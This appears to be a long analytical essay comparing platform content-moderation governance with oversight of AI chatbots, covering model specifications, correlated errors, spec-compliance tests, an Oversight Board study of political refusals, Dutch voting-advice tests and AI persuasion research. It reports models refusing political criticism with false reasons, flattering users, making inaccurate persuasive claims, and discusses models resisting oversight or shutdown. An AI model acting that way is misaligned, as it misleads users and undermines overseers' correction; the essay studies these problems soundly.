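In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Douek objects to the common picture of moderation as a kind of court, in which moderators apply rules to one post at a time and users appeal. Lawmakers who accept that picture give users more rights of appeal, and she calls the result "accountability theatre". The decisions that matter most come earlier, when a company designs its filters, sets their thresholds and decides which staff can overrule the moderators.

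Appeals also give a company a skewed view of its own mistakes. Douek told Hendrix that Meta's Oversight Board had received 20 times as many appeals from people whose own posts Facebook had removed as from people who wanted someone else's post removed. People care more about their own posts, and she saw no reason to think that Facebook was 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up.

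Complaints about chatbots are probably skewed too. A user who gets a refusal knows it and may be annoyed enough to report it, but a user who gets a confident, false answer often doesn't realise it's false, and one who gets flattery may press thumbs-up. A developer that learned mainly from complaints would end up with a model that flattered users too much and didn't refuse often enough.

Douek would separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or government relations. She would also have companies publish yearly plans explaining how they will enforce their rules and what could go wrong, and have auditors check the results. An AI company could plausibly separate its staff in this way too. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite doubts from some expert testers, and staff who weren't responsible for the product's popularity might have decided differently.

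Kate Klonick, another law professor, disputes much of this in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023). She replies that scholars, herself included, had for years described moderation as a system of filters, trade-offs and outside pressures. Her more serious objection is that plans and audits can become theatre too. She cites Ethan Bernstein's finding that watching factory workers more closely can lead them to hide more of what they do. She is also alarmed by Douek's suggestion that a government agency oversee the "quality" of moderation, a standard Douek admits is contested. Ari Waldman, who admired Douek's article in a review for Jotwell, likewise warned of companies that only make a show of compliance.

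Klonick is right that a good system still needs individual complaints. If a chatbot falsely lists a car park among Councillor Reed's property, he deserves a correction, however accurate the chatbot is on average. His complaint may also be the first sign that the model generates false property holdings for other councillors. Correcting only Reed's case would leave any such wider fault in place.

### OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution

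A behaviour specification puts some of these early decisions in writing. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values for its models: serving what people intend, avoiding harm, being truthful and open, helping people decide for themselves, and taking care over their work. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models have to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

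The document still relies heavily on an order of authority. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries that nobody else can change, businesses that build on the model direct it within those boundaries, and users direct it within whatever the businesses allow. The document also sets defaults, which rank below the fixed boundaries. Users can switch some off by asking, and the weakest stop applying when the context merely implies that the user wants something else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice. He thought many of the new examples had obvious answers and so would not teach a model how to handle hard cases.

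Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in its present form on January 22, 2026, consists mostly of explanation. It absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. For everything else, Anthropic explains what Claude should consider and why, and leaves the weighing to Claude. Mowshowitz says OpenAI focuses on rules of action while Anthropic focuses on character and virtue, and thinks OpenAI's October revision widened the difference. OpenAI added explanations of its existing principles but removed passages on loving humanity and being curious, which it regarded as matters of style.

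Choosing between giving a model rules and teaching it the reasons for them is partly a choice about which errors to prefer. A rule is easier to check, and a user who knows it can predict what the model will do, but it goes wrong in cases its author didn't foresee. A model that has learned the reason for the rule may handle such cases well, or it may reason its way to an exception nobody wanted.

Both companies make such choices openly in places. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants to send an angry email. The model can mention that he may regret it, but it should not replace his decision with its prediction of what he will later want. Some people will therefore send emails they wish they hadn't, and OpenAI prefers that to a model that overrules its users.

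Anthropic comes even closer to Douek's way of thinking, because it suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best reply to the whole group. If even one sender in a million could use the answer to cause a catastrophe, Claude should refuse everyone. If most senders have bad motives but could do little harm with the answer, it may still be right to help. A moderator deciding on one post can ask what that user meant, but Claude usually can't find out, so it has to act more like an official setting a policy.

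### When a model disagrees with its overseers

The two companies also share a preference about a much larger error. Anthropic wants Claude to put safety ahead of its other aims, including ethics, when they conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI during the current period. Claude may object or decline to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work or resist being shut down.

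Anthropic puts human oversight ahead of good behaviour because training is imperfect. A model could have bad values without knowing it, and people can't yet check reliably. Suppose a model always accepts correction. If its values are good, its developers will occasionally correct it when it was right, and something will be lost. If its values are bad, accepting correction lets the developers repair the model before it does serious damage. Anthropic accepts the losses in the first case and acknowledges that they may not be small.

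OpenAI's revision has a similar new section. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should support oversight, correction and shutdown, keep its actions understandable to people, and report signs that it or its oversight has gone wrong. OpenAI fits these principles into its chain of command, whereas Anthropic argues for them at length and hopes Claude will agree.

Platforms have no real equivalent to the risk that an AI system will resist changes to its values. A moderator who disagrees with Facebook's rules can resign or leak documents, but the rules themselves can't resist being changed.

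### 120,000 mistakes a week

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September 2026. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose each user sends ten messages a week, one in a thousand concerns a sensitive subject such as voting rights or suicide, and the model gets 99% of those right.

Those users send 12 billion messages a week, of which 12 million are sensitive. An error rate of 1% on the sensitive messages would produce 120,000 bad answers a week, or more than six million a year. If OpenAI made the model ten times as reliable, there would still be 12,000 a week, so a newspaper could report a new, real failure on its front page every day without showing that the model was getting worse.

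So far the model looks just like Facebook. The difference lies in how the mistakes are distributed.

Human moderators make many of their mistakes independently of one another. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes a typical contractor as reviewing hundreds of items a day, spending seconds on each, and having to memorize complicated rules that often change. One moderator may be tired and another may have missed the latest update, so two people who post the same joke may get different results. A model's mistakes come from one set of weights, so every user who asks the same kind of question may get the same mistake.

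Suppose the 12 million sensitive messages fall into 100 equally common kinds, each with 120,000 messages a week. One kind is from people with a criminal record asking whether they can vote. Model S makes scattered errors, failing on 1% of the messages of each kind. Model C answers the other 99 kinds perfectly but wrongly tells everyone with a record that they can't vote.

| | Model S | Model C |
|---|---|---|
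| Bad answers a week | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Overall error rate | 1% | 1% |
| People with a record who get a wrong answer | 1,200 | 120,000 |
| Chance that a person with a record gets it wrong twice running | 1 in 10,000 | Certain |

The averages are identical, but Model C could keep a whole group of citizens from voting. Asking again, appealing to another copy of Model C, or comparing answers with a friend who used the same chatbot won't help them. In content moderation, an appeal can correct a scattered mistake because a second moderator may see the post differently.

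A test can easily miss the problem. If a tester draws 500 questions at random from users' messages, each model will get about five wrong. The tester has to sort the failures by subject to notice that Model C's are all about criminal records. If the test has no questions on that subject, Model C will get full marks.

Under China's national standard, a model could pass the test while failing every question on a given political risk. With the smallest question bank the standard allows, a test of 1,000 questions might include only about 25 on that risk. A model that failed only those 25 would score 97.5%, well above the pass mark.

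Shared, predictable errors are at least easier to fix once somebody has found them. Because Model C fails every time, OpenAI can reproduce the fault from a single complaint, and one successful repair helps all 120,000 people, although retraining can affect other answers. Model S's engineers see a different failure each time, with no obvious cause. Douek notes that automated tools may err more predictably than people.

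Real services fall between the two models. Chatbots vary their answers, and a small change of wording can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Platforms make shared errors too, since a badly written rule misleads every moderator who follows it, and Facebook's mask filter affected volunteers across the country. Platforms have also given such filters a growing share of the work. Still, a chatbot's errors are probably more closely shared than a human workforce's. Anthropic lists this among the ways Claude's position differs from a human professional's, and warns that copies of the same model make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound.

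A developer should publish its error rates for each kind of question and each kind of user, and show the worst figure as prominently as the average.

### Whether models follow their specifications

When OpenAI published its 2025 version of the Model Spec, it began measuring how well its models followed the document. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the company used AI-generated prompts reviewed by experts, covering routine and difficult cases, and ran a pilot study with more than 1,000 users. Early results showed improvement, though OpenAI acknowledged that it had more to do.

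Outside researchers have since run their own tests. In *SpecEval*, from September 2025, Ahmed Ahmed, Kevin Klyman and colleagues wrote prompts to test more than 100 statements from developers' published specifications, then had a developer's own model judge whether the answers complied. This is a modest standard, because a company's model should at least follow the company's rules as judged by the company's own model. Across 16 models from six developers, they found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

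A month later, in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Jifan Zhang, Henry Sleight and colleagues looked for cases where specifications fail. They generated more than 300,000 requests in which two reasonable values conflict. In one, a user asks for help charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, and the business's success conflicts with fairness to its customers. A specification that favours both values doesn't tell the model which to put first.

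The researchers put the requests to 12 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which diverged sharply in more than 70,000 cases. They reasoned that if models trained on similar principles behave very differently, the principles are probably unclear or contradictory. To check, they tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. Cases in which all five broke it were 5 to 13 times as common among the requests that divided the models most.

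That finding suggests that violations cluster around particular conflicts, and that several models from one company can fail on the same request, as with Model C in the arithmetic above. The measurement is rough, however. The researchers used three AI models to judge compliance, and the judges agreed only moderately. Some of the disagreement arose because capable readers could interpret the same passage of the specification in different ways. The researchers also designed the requests to be difficult, so the results can't show how often ordinary users encounter a violation.

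When OpenAI published the October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, it said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text and that it was exploring new training methods, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). The Model Spec therefore describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which may differ from how ChatGPT behaves now.

A developer can also close the gap by changing the specification. Neumann and colleagues warn that communities that hand moderation to AI may reword their rules to suit what the software can apply. AI developers have the same temptation, because a vague specification is easy to obey. A high compliance score therefore means little unless the specification commits the developer to something specific. OpenAI's decision to retire much of its detailed guidance on style may well be sensible, but it leaves testers with fewer rules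 to check.

### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The European Union's Digital Services Act turns part of this approach into law. Its strictest duties, including yearly risk assessments and independent audits, apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The assessments cover "systemic risks" to fundamental rights, public health, children and elections. Companies must also give approved researchers access to data, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

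ChatGPT is big enough to be designated. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature alone had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU over the six months to the end of September 2025. But the duties apply only once the European Commission designates a service, and in late 2025 it was still assessing whether to designate ChatGPT.

ChatGPT is hard to classify under the act. It fits the definition of a search engine better than that of an online platform, which it fits badly because its answers are private. The act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and that may return the results in any format, which could include a written summary. However, ChatGPT answers many questions from its weights without searching. If the designation covered only search, a voter who asked about her rights might get two answers in one conversation, one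 subject to the act's strictest duties and one outside them, although the same trained tendencies shaped both.

If ChatGPT were treated as a search engine, it would face the act's risk assessments and audits but not individual appeals, because the rules on internal complaints and outside dispute settlement apply to platforms. Douek might like that result, since she told Hendrix that such appeals would do little for accuracy and mocked the idea of keeping them open for six months after a Facebook post. But a person like Reed would need another way to get a correction, such as a defamation suit.

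The timing of the assessments fits AI less well. A company has to assess the risks every year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter people added no visible feature. Over a weekend, it changed how an existing feature behaved, and OpenAI could have argued that no new assessment was due. A rule written for AI would need to count a substantial change in the weights or the system prompt as a launch.

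Douek's more basic doubt about the act is that officials will struggle to judge how dangerous lawful speech is to society. She also thinks an American law requiring companies to assess this danger would be unconstitutional. She would instead have companies assess the risk that they fail to enforce their own rules. For OpenAI, that would mean reporting where ChatGPT departs from the Model Spec. This would keep officials from judging which political answers are good, but it would let OpenAI write the rules it is tested on.

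The European version can address a harm that the company's rules overlook, but it gives officials more influence over lawful answers. Both versions depend on what the auditor is shown. An auditor who received only Model C's overall error rate would learn that it answered 99% of sensitive questions correctly, but not that it had told some people not to vote.

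## Meta's Oversight Board as a model for reviewing AI values

Auditors under the Digital Services Act examine a whole service once a year, while Meta's Oversight Board starts with one post and one user who thinks the company wrongly decided what to do about it. The Board's members now argue that AI companies need something similar, and in 2026 the Board itself tested ten AI models.

### How the Board works

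Facebook, now Meta, announced the Oversight Board in 2018, amid public anger over its handling of users' data and of hate speech in Myanmar. According to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years, people inside the company had accepted that executives should not make the hardest decisions about speech alone.

A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Board to hear a case about a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads, and Meta can refer cases too. The Board's 20 members choose a small number of cases, invite public comments and publish their reasons. They ask whether Meta's decision followed the company's own rules and was compatible with international human rights law. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor on the Board, told Lawfare that he thinks of this as judicial review, with Meta's rules in place of statutes.

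Meta has promised to obey the Oversight Board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up. It must respond publicly to the Board's recommendations about its rules and systems, but may reject them. Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust with separate trustees, so it can't take back money it has committed if it dislikes a ruling.

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations by the Board. According to the Board, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. In that figure, a small wording change counts as much as a new policy.

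Some of the changes were substantial. Meta keeps banks of forbidden images, and its software removes any copies that users post. One bank wrongly included a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. After a 2022 case about the cartoon, the Board urged Meta to recheck images when users kept winning appeals over their removal, and Meta set up a team to manage the banks better. This advice probably protected far more people than the ruling itself, which restored one user's cartoon. In another case, Meta agreed to stop treating an Iranian protest slogan against Ayatollah Khamenei as a threat, and Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% among the accounts measured.

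### What Meta can ignore

The Oversight Board's 200 decisions since January 2021 average about three a month. At the rate Facebook reported for late 2020, it acted on 200 pieces of content every 15 seconds. Supreme courts also hear few cases, but lower courts have to follow their reasoning, whereas Meta has to apply a Board decision only to the post in question.

The Board also depends on Meta for money. Meta committed $130 million at the launch, $150 million in 2022, and at least $30 million a year for three years from 2024, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. It cut the Board's funding in 2026, then added $13 million to keep it going through 2028, according to Platformer reporting cited in TechYes' *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026). The irrevocable trust protects money that Meta has already promised,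 but Meta has no obligation to promise more.

Meta did the most damage to the Board's standing in January 2025, when it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its hate speech rules without asking the Board. A coalition of more than 250 campaigners and fact-checkers urged the Board's members to resign, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The members stayed, and the Board criticized the changes as "hastily announced". Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* reports that Meta declined to commit to any substantive change in response.

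In September 2026 the Board was urging Meta to keep professional fact-checkers in 16 Latin American countries, where the company was testing a replacement in which users add notes to posts (The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026)). Meta has to restore a post if the Board orders it to, but it doesn't have to consult the Board before changing the rules for all posts.

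### A test of ten models

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) was the Oversight Board's first research on a subject other than social media. In March 2026, the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI with seven kinds of request. Two were for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Three were yes-or-no questions about whether someone in power had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against them, and whether the user should support them. The other two were for an argument that violence against the target was justified and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

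The targets came from five places that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place the Board chose a high office, a named person, an institution or ruling party, and the government in general. It sent every prompt five times, for a total of 14,000 requests, and received 13,524 usable answers. Software sorted the answers into refusals and compliance, and its results matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a sample.

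| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Violent material | 94% | 92% |

The Board estimated that the odds of refusing to write criticism were about 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places, after allowing for differences between models, places and targets. The uncertainty range is wide, from 2.75 to 27, because the sample had only five places in each group.

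Some refusals also came with false reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 turned down all five requests for a flyer against President Xi Jinping. In one refusal, it said it could not criticize Xi "or any other political leader", but it wrote all five flyers against President Trump.

The models were equally willing to give opinions about governments in permissive and restrictive places. However, they were more likely to tell users to support governments in permissive places, and more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against governments in restrictive ones. These findings seem to conflict, but many of the answers against protest appear to reflect the risk to the user. Of the 232 answers that advised against protest in restrictive places, 57% mentioned risk in the accompanying reasoning, compared with 12% of 145 in permissive places. The Board nevertheless counted all of these answers as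 favourable to the government, although warning someone in Riyadh that she could go to prison for protesting does not express support for the Saudi government.

Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast accounted for most of the difference over support, and Llama and the two DeepSeek models accounted for most of the difference over protest. Models that usually declined to give an opinion had little effect on the results. The Board found no significant difference between the two groups on whether leaders had done a good job.

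### What the study leaves open

The Board admits that it used few prompts, all in English, and that it can't tell whether training data, post-training or deliberate restrictions caused the refusals. It tested the models through developer interfaces, with the hosting companies' extra filters switched off, so the results may not match what people see in an app. The models may also have changed since the tests. Taiwan, which protects free speech well, had a higher refusal rate than one of the restrictive countries, so laws against criticism can't fully explain the refusals.

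The Board's conclusion that foreign censorship is reaching free countries needs more care. The Board sent its requests from Australia and treats them as coming from an Australian user. But a model reached this way normally isn't given the user's location, and the flyer prompt began with the statement that there was a protest in the country concerned. A model could reasonably have inferred that the user was there and refused for her safety. That would not explain a refusal to write a limerick, though, and the pattern is suspicious enough that developers should investigate it.

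The Board tested Meta's Llama along with other models, and states that Meta had no part in the research. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026) notes that the Board has no formal way to influence the companies whose models it tested. It could publish its findings, as any university could, but it couldn't require the companies to respond.

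### Three requirements and Anthropic's trust

Yoshino and his fellow Board member Ronaldo Lemos want AI companies to give outside reviewers more power than that. They say the reviewers must be independent and come from many parts of the world, with secure funding, control over their own membership and the power to make some binding decisions. The reviewers must also apply standards that the company can't change for its own convenience. Finally, the public must be able to see what the reviewers decided, how they reached the decision and what the company did in response.

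The Board only partly meets the second requirement. Yoshino and Lemos cite Meta's rules as one example of a suitable standard, yet Meta rewrote those rules in January 2025 without consulting the Board. Human rights law is more stable because Meta doesn't write it. It also suits a study of refusals, since it strongly protects political criticism. It gives much less guidance on how frankly a model should advise a man about to put his savings into a café.

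Yoshino and Lemos credit Anthropic with doing more than many of its peers. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body meant to hold the company to its mission, and the trust's appointees now form a majority of the company's board. But in July 2026 Yoshino and Lemos complained that the trust worked in "near-total opacity". Its governing agreement was not public, its trustees served only one-year terms, and shareholders had little-understood powers to override it.

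Anthropic's own account is more favourable. Its 2023 announcement of the trust described an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. It presented the shareholders' override, available only to a large supermajority, as a safeguard for an untested design. The company's filing to go public disclosed more in October 2026. Fortune reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026) that trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, and that the trust's power has no end date but can be amended. A company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of the board majority chosen by the trust.

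The trust can replace directors who let Claude's values go wrong, which is far more than the Oversight Board can do to Meta's leadership. But users can't ask the trust to review a refusal, as they can ask the Board to review a moderation decision, and the trust doesn't publish rulings on Claude's answers. In the Oversight Board's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Suzanne Nossel, another Board member, objects that Claude's constitution similarly gives users no rights and sets out no procedure for settling conflicts among its aims.

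### What a case would be

Suppose Hana, a student in Brisbane, asks a chatbot to write a flyer against the Saudi crown prince, and it declines. She regenerates the response, and this time it writes the flyer.

When Meta removes a post, the Board can read what the user wrote. Hana got two different answers to the same request, and a reviewer who repeated it might get a third. To examine the refusal, the reviewer would need her whole conversation, the system prompt, anything the chatbot remembered about her, and the same version of the model, which the company may have retired by then. Hana would also have to hand over a private chat, which someone planning a protest might not want to do.

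Appeals would come from a narrower group than they do at Meta. On Facebook, anyone who sees a post can object to it, but only Hana saw the refusal she received. Councillor Reed would not know that a chatbot had invented a car park for him unless somebody told him. A review body for AI should therefore accept cases from journalists, researchers and campaign groups who can show a result others can repeat. They could do this with their own prompts, without exposing anyone's conversation.

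Deciding what a ruling should order is also harder. Restoring a deleted post gives its author most of what she wanted, but Hana has no use for a flyer months after the protest. An order to change the model's weights could alter answers on other subjects, as attempts to correct models in 2025 showed. A better order would specify the result and let the developer choose the method. For example, it could require the developer to bring the gap in refusal rates below five percentage points within six months and to publish the test.

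### How many refusals show a pattern

One refusal reveals very little about whether a model refuses more often for some leaders than for others. One hypothetical model refuses 14% of requests for critical flyers, whoever the target is. Another refuses 14% for most leaders but 34% for leaders like the crown prince. If 1,000 people ask each model for a flyer against him, the first refuses about 140 of them and the second about 340. Both models leave many people with a genuine complaint, so a reviewer who receives one complaint can't tell which kind of model it is about.

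To find out, the reviewer has to send requests about both groups of leaders and count the refusals. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.14 × 0.86 + 0.34 × 0.66) ÷ (0.34 − 0.14)² ≈ 68

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the reviewer an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. The middle part measures how much the counts vary by chance, and the last part is the gap squared. The reviewer needs about 68 requests per group, or 136 in all. Smaller gaps require many more requests, such as about 238 per group to tell 14% from 24%.

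The formula assumes that the trials are independent. The Board sent each model 200 requests for critical material per group, made up of 40 prompts repeated five times. If a model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, the repeats add no information and the effective sample is 40, which is fewer than 68. The combined result for all ten models is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one of them.

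A single complaint is still useful as a lead. Hana's reviewer could send her request five times about the crown prince and five times about King Charles. The result can be clear, as it was when Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests about one of Xi and Trump and none about the other. If the model had been equally likely to refuse requests about either man, a split like that would occur at most about once in 500 comparisons. Ten requests can therefore expose unequal treatment of two leaders, but they can't show how a model treats restrictive governments in general.

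### Answers, test results or the specification

A review body could examine single answers, test results or the behaviour specification itself.

| | Single answer | Test results | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can bring a case | Usually only the user | Anyone who can repeat the test | Anyone who has read it |
| What a ruling can order | An explanation or a correction | A target and a deadline | A new or clearer rule |
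| What it can miss | The overall pattern | Anything nobody tested | Whether the model complies |

Reviewing single answers makes the most sense when an identifiable person has suffered, as Reed has. It is a poor way to judge a model's values, because they show up only across many answers.

Reviewing the specification takes little effort, and it covers decisions the developer made before anyone asked the model a question. Reviewers could ask whether a model should ever refuse to criticize a head of state and whether the specification makes this clear. This is similar to how the Board compares Meta's rules with human rights law. But a developer could adopt a good rule about political criticism while its model kept refusing to mock the King of Thailand.

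Reviewers should mainly examine test results and judge them against the specification. As under Douek's approach, they could then check whether a developer kept its promises without deciding which leaders deserve criticism. They would still need to question the specification if the developer promised too little in it.

The Oversight Board's rulings bind Meta on single posts, but the Board can only advise on rules and systems. Copying this arrangement exactly would give reviewers of AI values binding power where the analogy with content moderation is weakest. An AI company should instead bind itself to run the tests its reviewers ask for, publish the results and keep the promises in its own specification. The reviewers' views on what the specification should say could remain advisory, so that a small unelected panel doesn't decide the values of a model that millions of people use.

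### Who would do the reviewing

A panel that mostly rules on speech would need technical help with this work. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) proposes placing outside specialists inside AI companies. They would study the models, serious incidents and the companies' training and safeguards, so they could measure a refusal gap and look for its cause. No AI company could own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings.

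These conditions may not be enough. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the Forum's twelve member organizations share people and funders and have close ties to the AI industry. One of his examples is the nonprofit Guidelight, whose chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer could still hesitate to offend people who might next fund or hire its staff. The Oversight Board has a more obvious version of this problem, since Meta is widely known to fund it.

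Support for outside review is broad but scattered. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters on AI published between July and October 2026. All four treated independent oversight as essential, but few people had signed more than one. The Just Security proposal for layered oversight includes "user councils", which would give a say to people whom neither lawyers nor engineers represent.

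The Oversight Board would like to do some of this work itself. Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reported that some AI companies had privately signalled interest, but Meta had so far declined to let the Board work for others. In May 2026 Quartz reported that the question was still unresolved and that Meta had yet to transfer part of the Board's 2028 funding.

The Board then appealed directly to AI developers in an open letter of October 1, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to a summary by Sina Finance (2026), the Board argued that any oversight body must have a diverse membership, be independent of the companies it oversees and not work in isolation. No AI company appears to have announced an agreement with the Board since then, though any of them could set up a similar body without Meta's permission.

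## The Dutch voting-advice test and persuasion in private conversation

An outside body can test a chatbot without the developer's agreement. On October 21, 2025, eight days before a Dutch general election, the Dutch data protection authority published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat as voting advisers. It warned voters not to use them for voting advice.

### A test with invented voters

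The Netherlands has two well-known online voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, which ask roughly 30 policy questions and match people's answers to the parties' positions. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens used their statements to build voter profiles that fitted each party, according to its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026). It built 200 profiles per party, according to *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025). It then asked the chatbots for the three best parties for each profile and compared their advice with the party the profile was built to fit.

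In about 56% of cases, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. Fifteen parties held seats in parliament, so if the profiles covered them equally, a perfectly accurate adviser would have put those two first about 13% of the time. One chatbot did so in more than 80% of cases, according to the University of Amsterdam (2025), and several parties almost never came up, even for voters who matched them perfectly. The authority calls this a "vacuum cleaner effect", in which one party on each side draws in the voters around it and the centre disappears. D66, a centrist party that the chatbots rarely recommended, later won the most votes.

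The Jakarta Post (2025) reported that the authority did not think the bias was deliberate. Its project manager, Joost van der Burgt, suggested that a model trained to predict likely text picks the party that seems a safe choice for someone at that end of the spectrum. This is plausible for the PVV, but it doesn't explain why the chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, since JA21 is a young party that has had less media coverage.

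Few voters type 30 policy positions into a chatbot, so the test may not show what advice someone would get after mentioning only rent and hospital waiting times. The 56% figure counts only first choices, so a chatbot that ranked the right party second scores no better than one that left it out. The test also can't show how many people asked for such advice or followed it.

Later tests suggest the problem extended beyond one election. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, the authority tested five chatbots and found that fewer than 1% of their recommendations named a specific local party, according to the technology company Beeble. Such parties often win a large share of the local vote. A Danish analysis, described in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), also found that chatbots tended to favour certain parties. In Spain, a study from November 2026 found that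 chatbots mostly avoided recommending a party, although Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference (Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026)).

### What rivals never hear

If a Dutch broadcaster had told viewers with Christian Democratic views to vote for Wilders, the Christian Democrats would have known that evening. They could have quoted the programme, complained about it and answered it on another channel. When a chatbot gives a voter the same advice, her party doesn't know the conversation took place. The mistake is also hard for the voter to spot, because she asked the chatbot without knowing which party suited her.

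In early 2026, several voting aids that ran on language models appeared as public websites before the Dutch municipal elections. Local media reported that they gave wrong information, and that one recommended parties that weren't standing. Politicians in Gouda and Leiden objected. According to a set of parliamentary questions and answers, *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Bikker and Heerma, 2026), the creator of one site, keus.nl, which ran on Claude, had taken it offline by March 13. Rival parties could check keus.nl because anyone could open it. They would have had much more trouble discovering the same errors in private chats with Claude, because of the privacy rather than the AI.

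The minister, Pieter Heerma, also told parliament that no Dutch body had the power to act against unreliable or opaque AI voting aids, so he was talking to chatbot companies instead. The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for systems used to influence how people vote, but it is unclear whether a general chatbot would count as one. The EU has postponed those rules to December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

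Privacy also hides plain factual errors. In October 2026, researchers put voters' practical questions to seven American chatbots and AI search tools and found that 13.9% of the answers were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports these figures in its summary of an NPR report. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Election officials would probably contact a newspaper the same day it printed the wrong registration deadline, but a chatbot user may not learn of the error until a polling station turns her away.

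### How far a chatbot can move opinions

The largest study of AI persuasion appeared in *Science* in December 2025. An earlier version of the paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed the issue with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

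On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the model had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. When the researchers combined the most persuasive methods, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. In the most persuasive combination, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and almost 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims don't seem to be why the models were persuasive, since telling one model to make things up increased its false claims but did not make it significantly more persuasive.

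A second team, led by Hause Lin, studied real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same month. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and tailored its case to each person's stated political preferences. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposition voters by about ten points. Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

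In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to be truthful. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), warn that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what the models "know". So even if a developer gave every campaign the same tool on the same terms, one side's voters could still get less accurate information.

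The models also out-persuade experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions.

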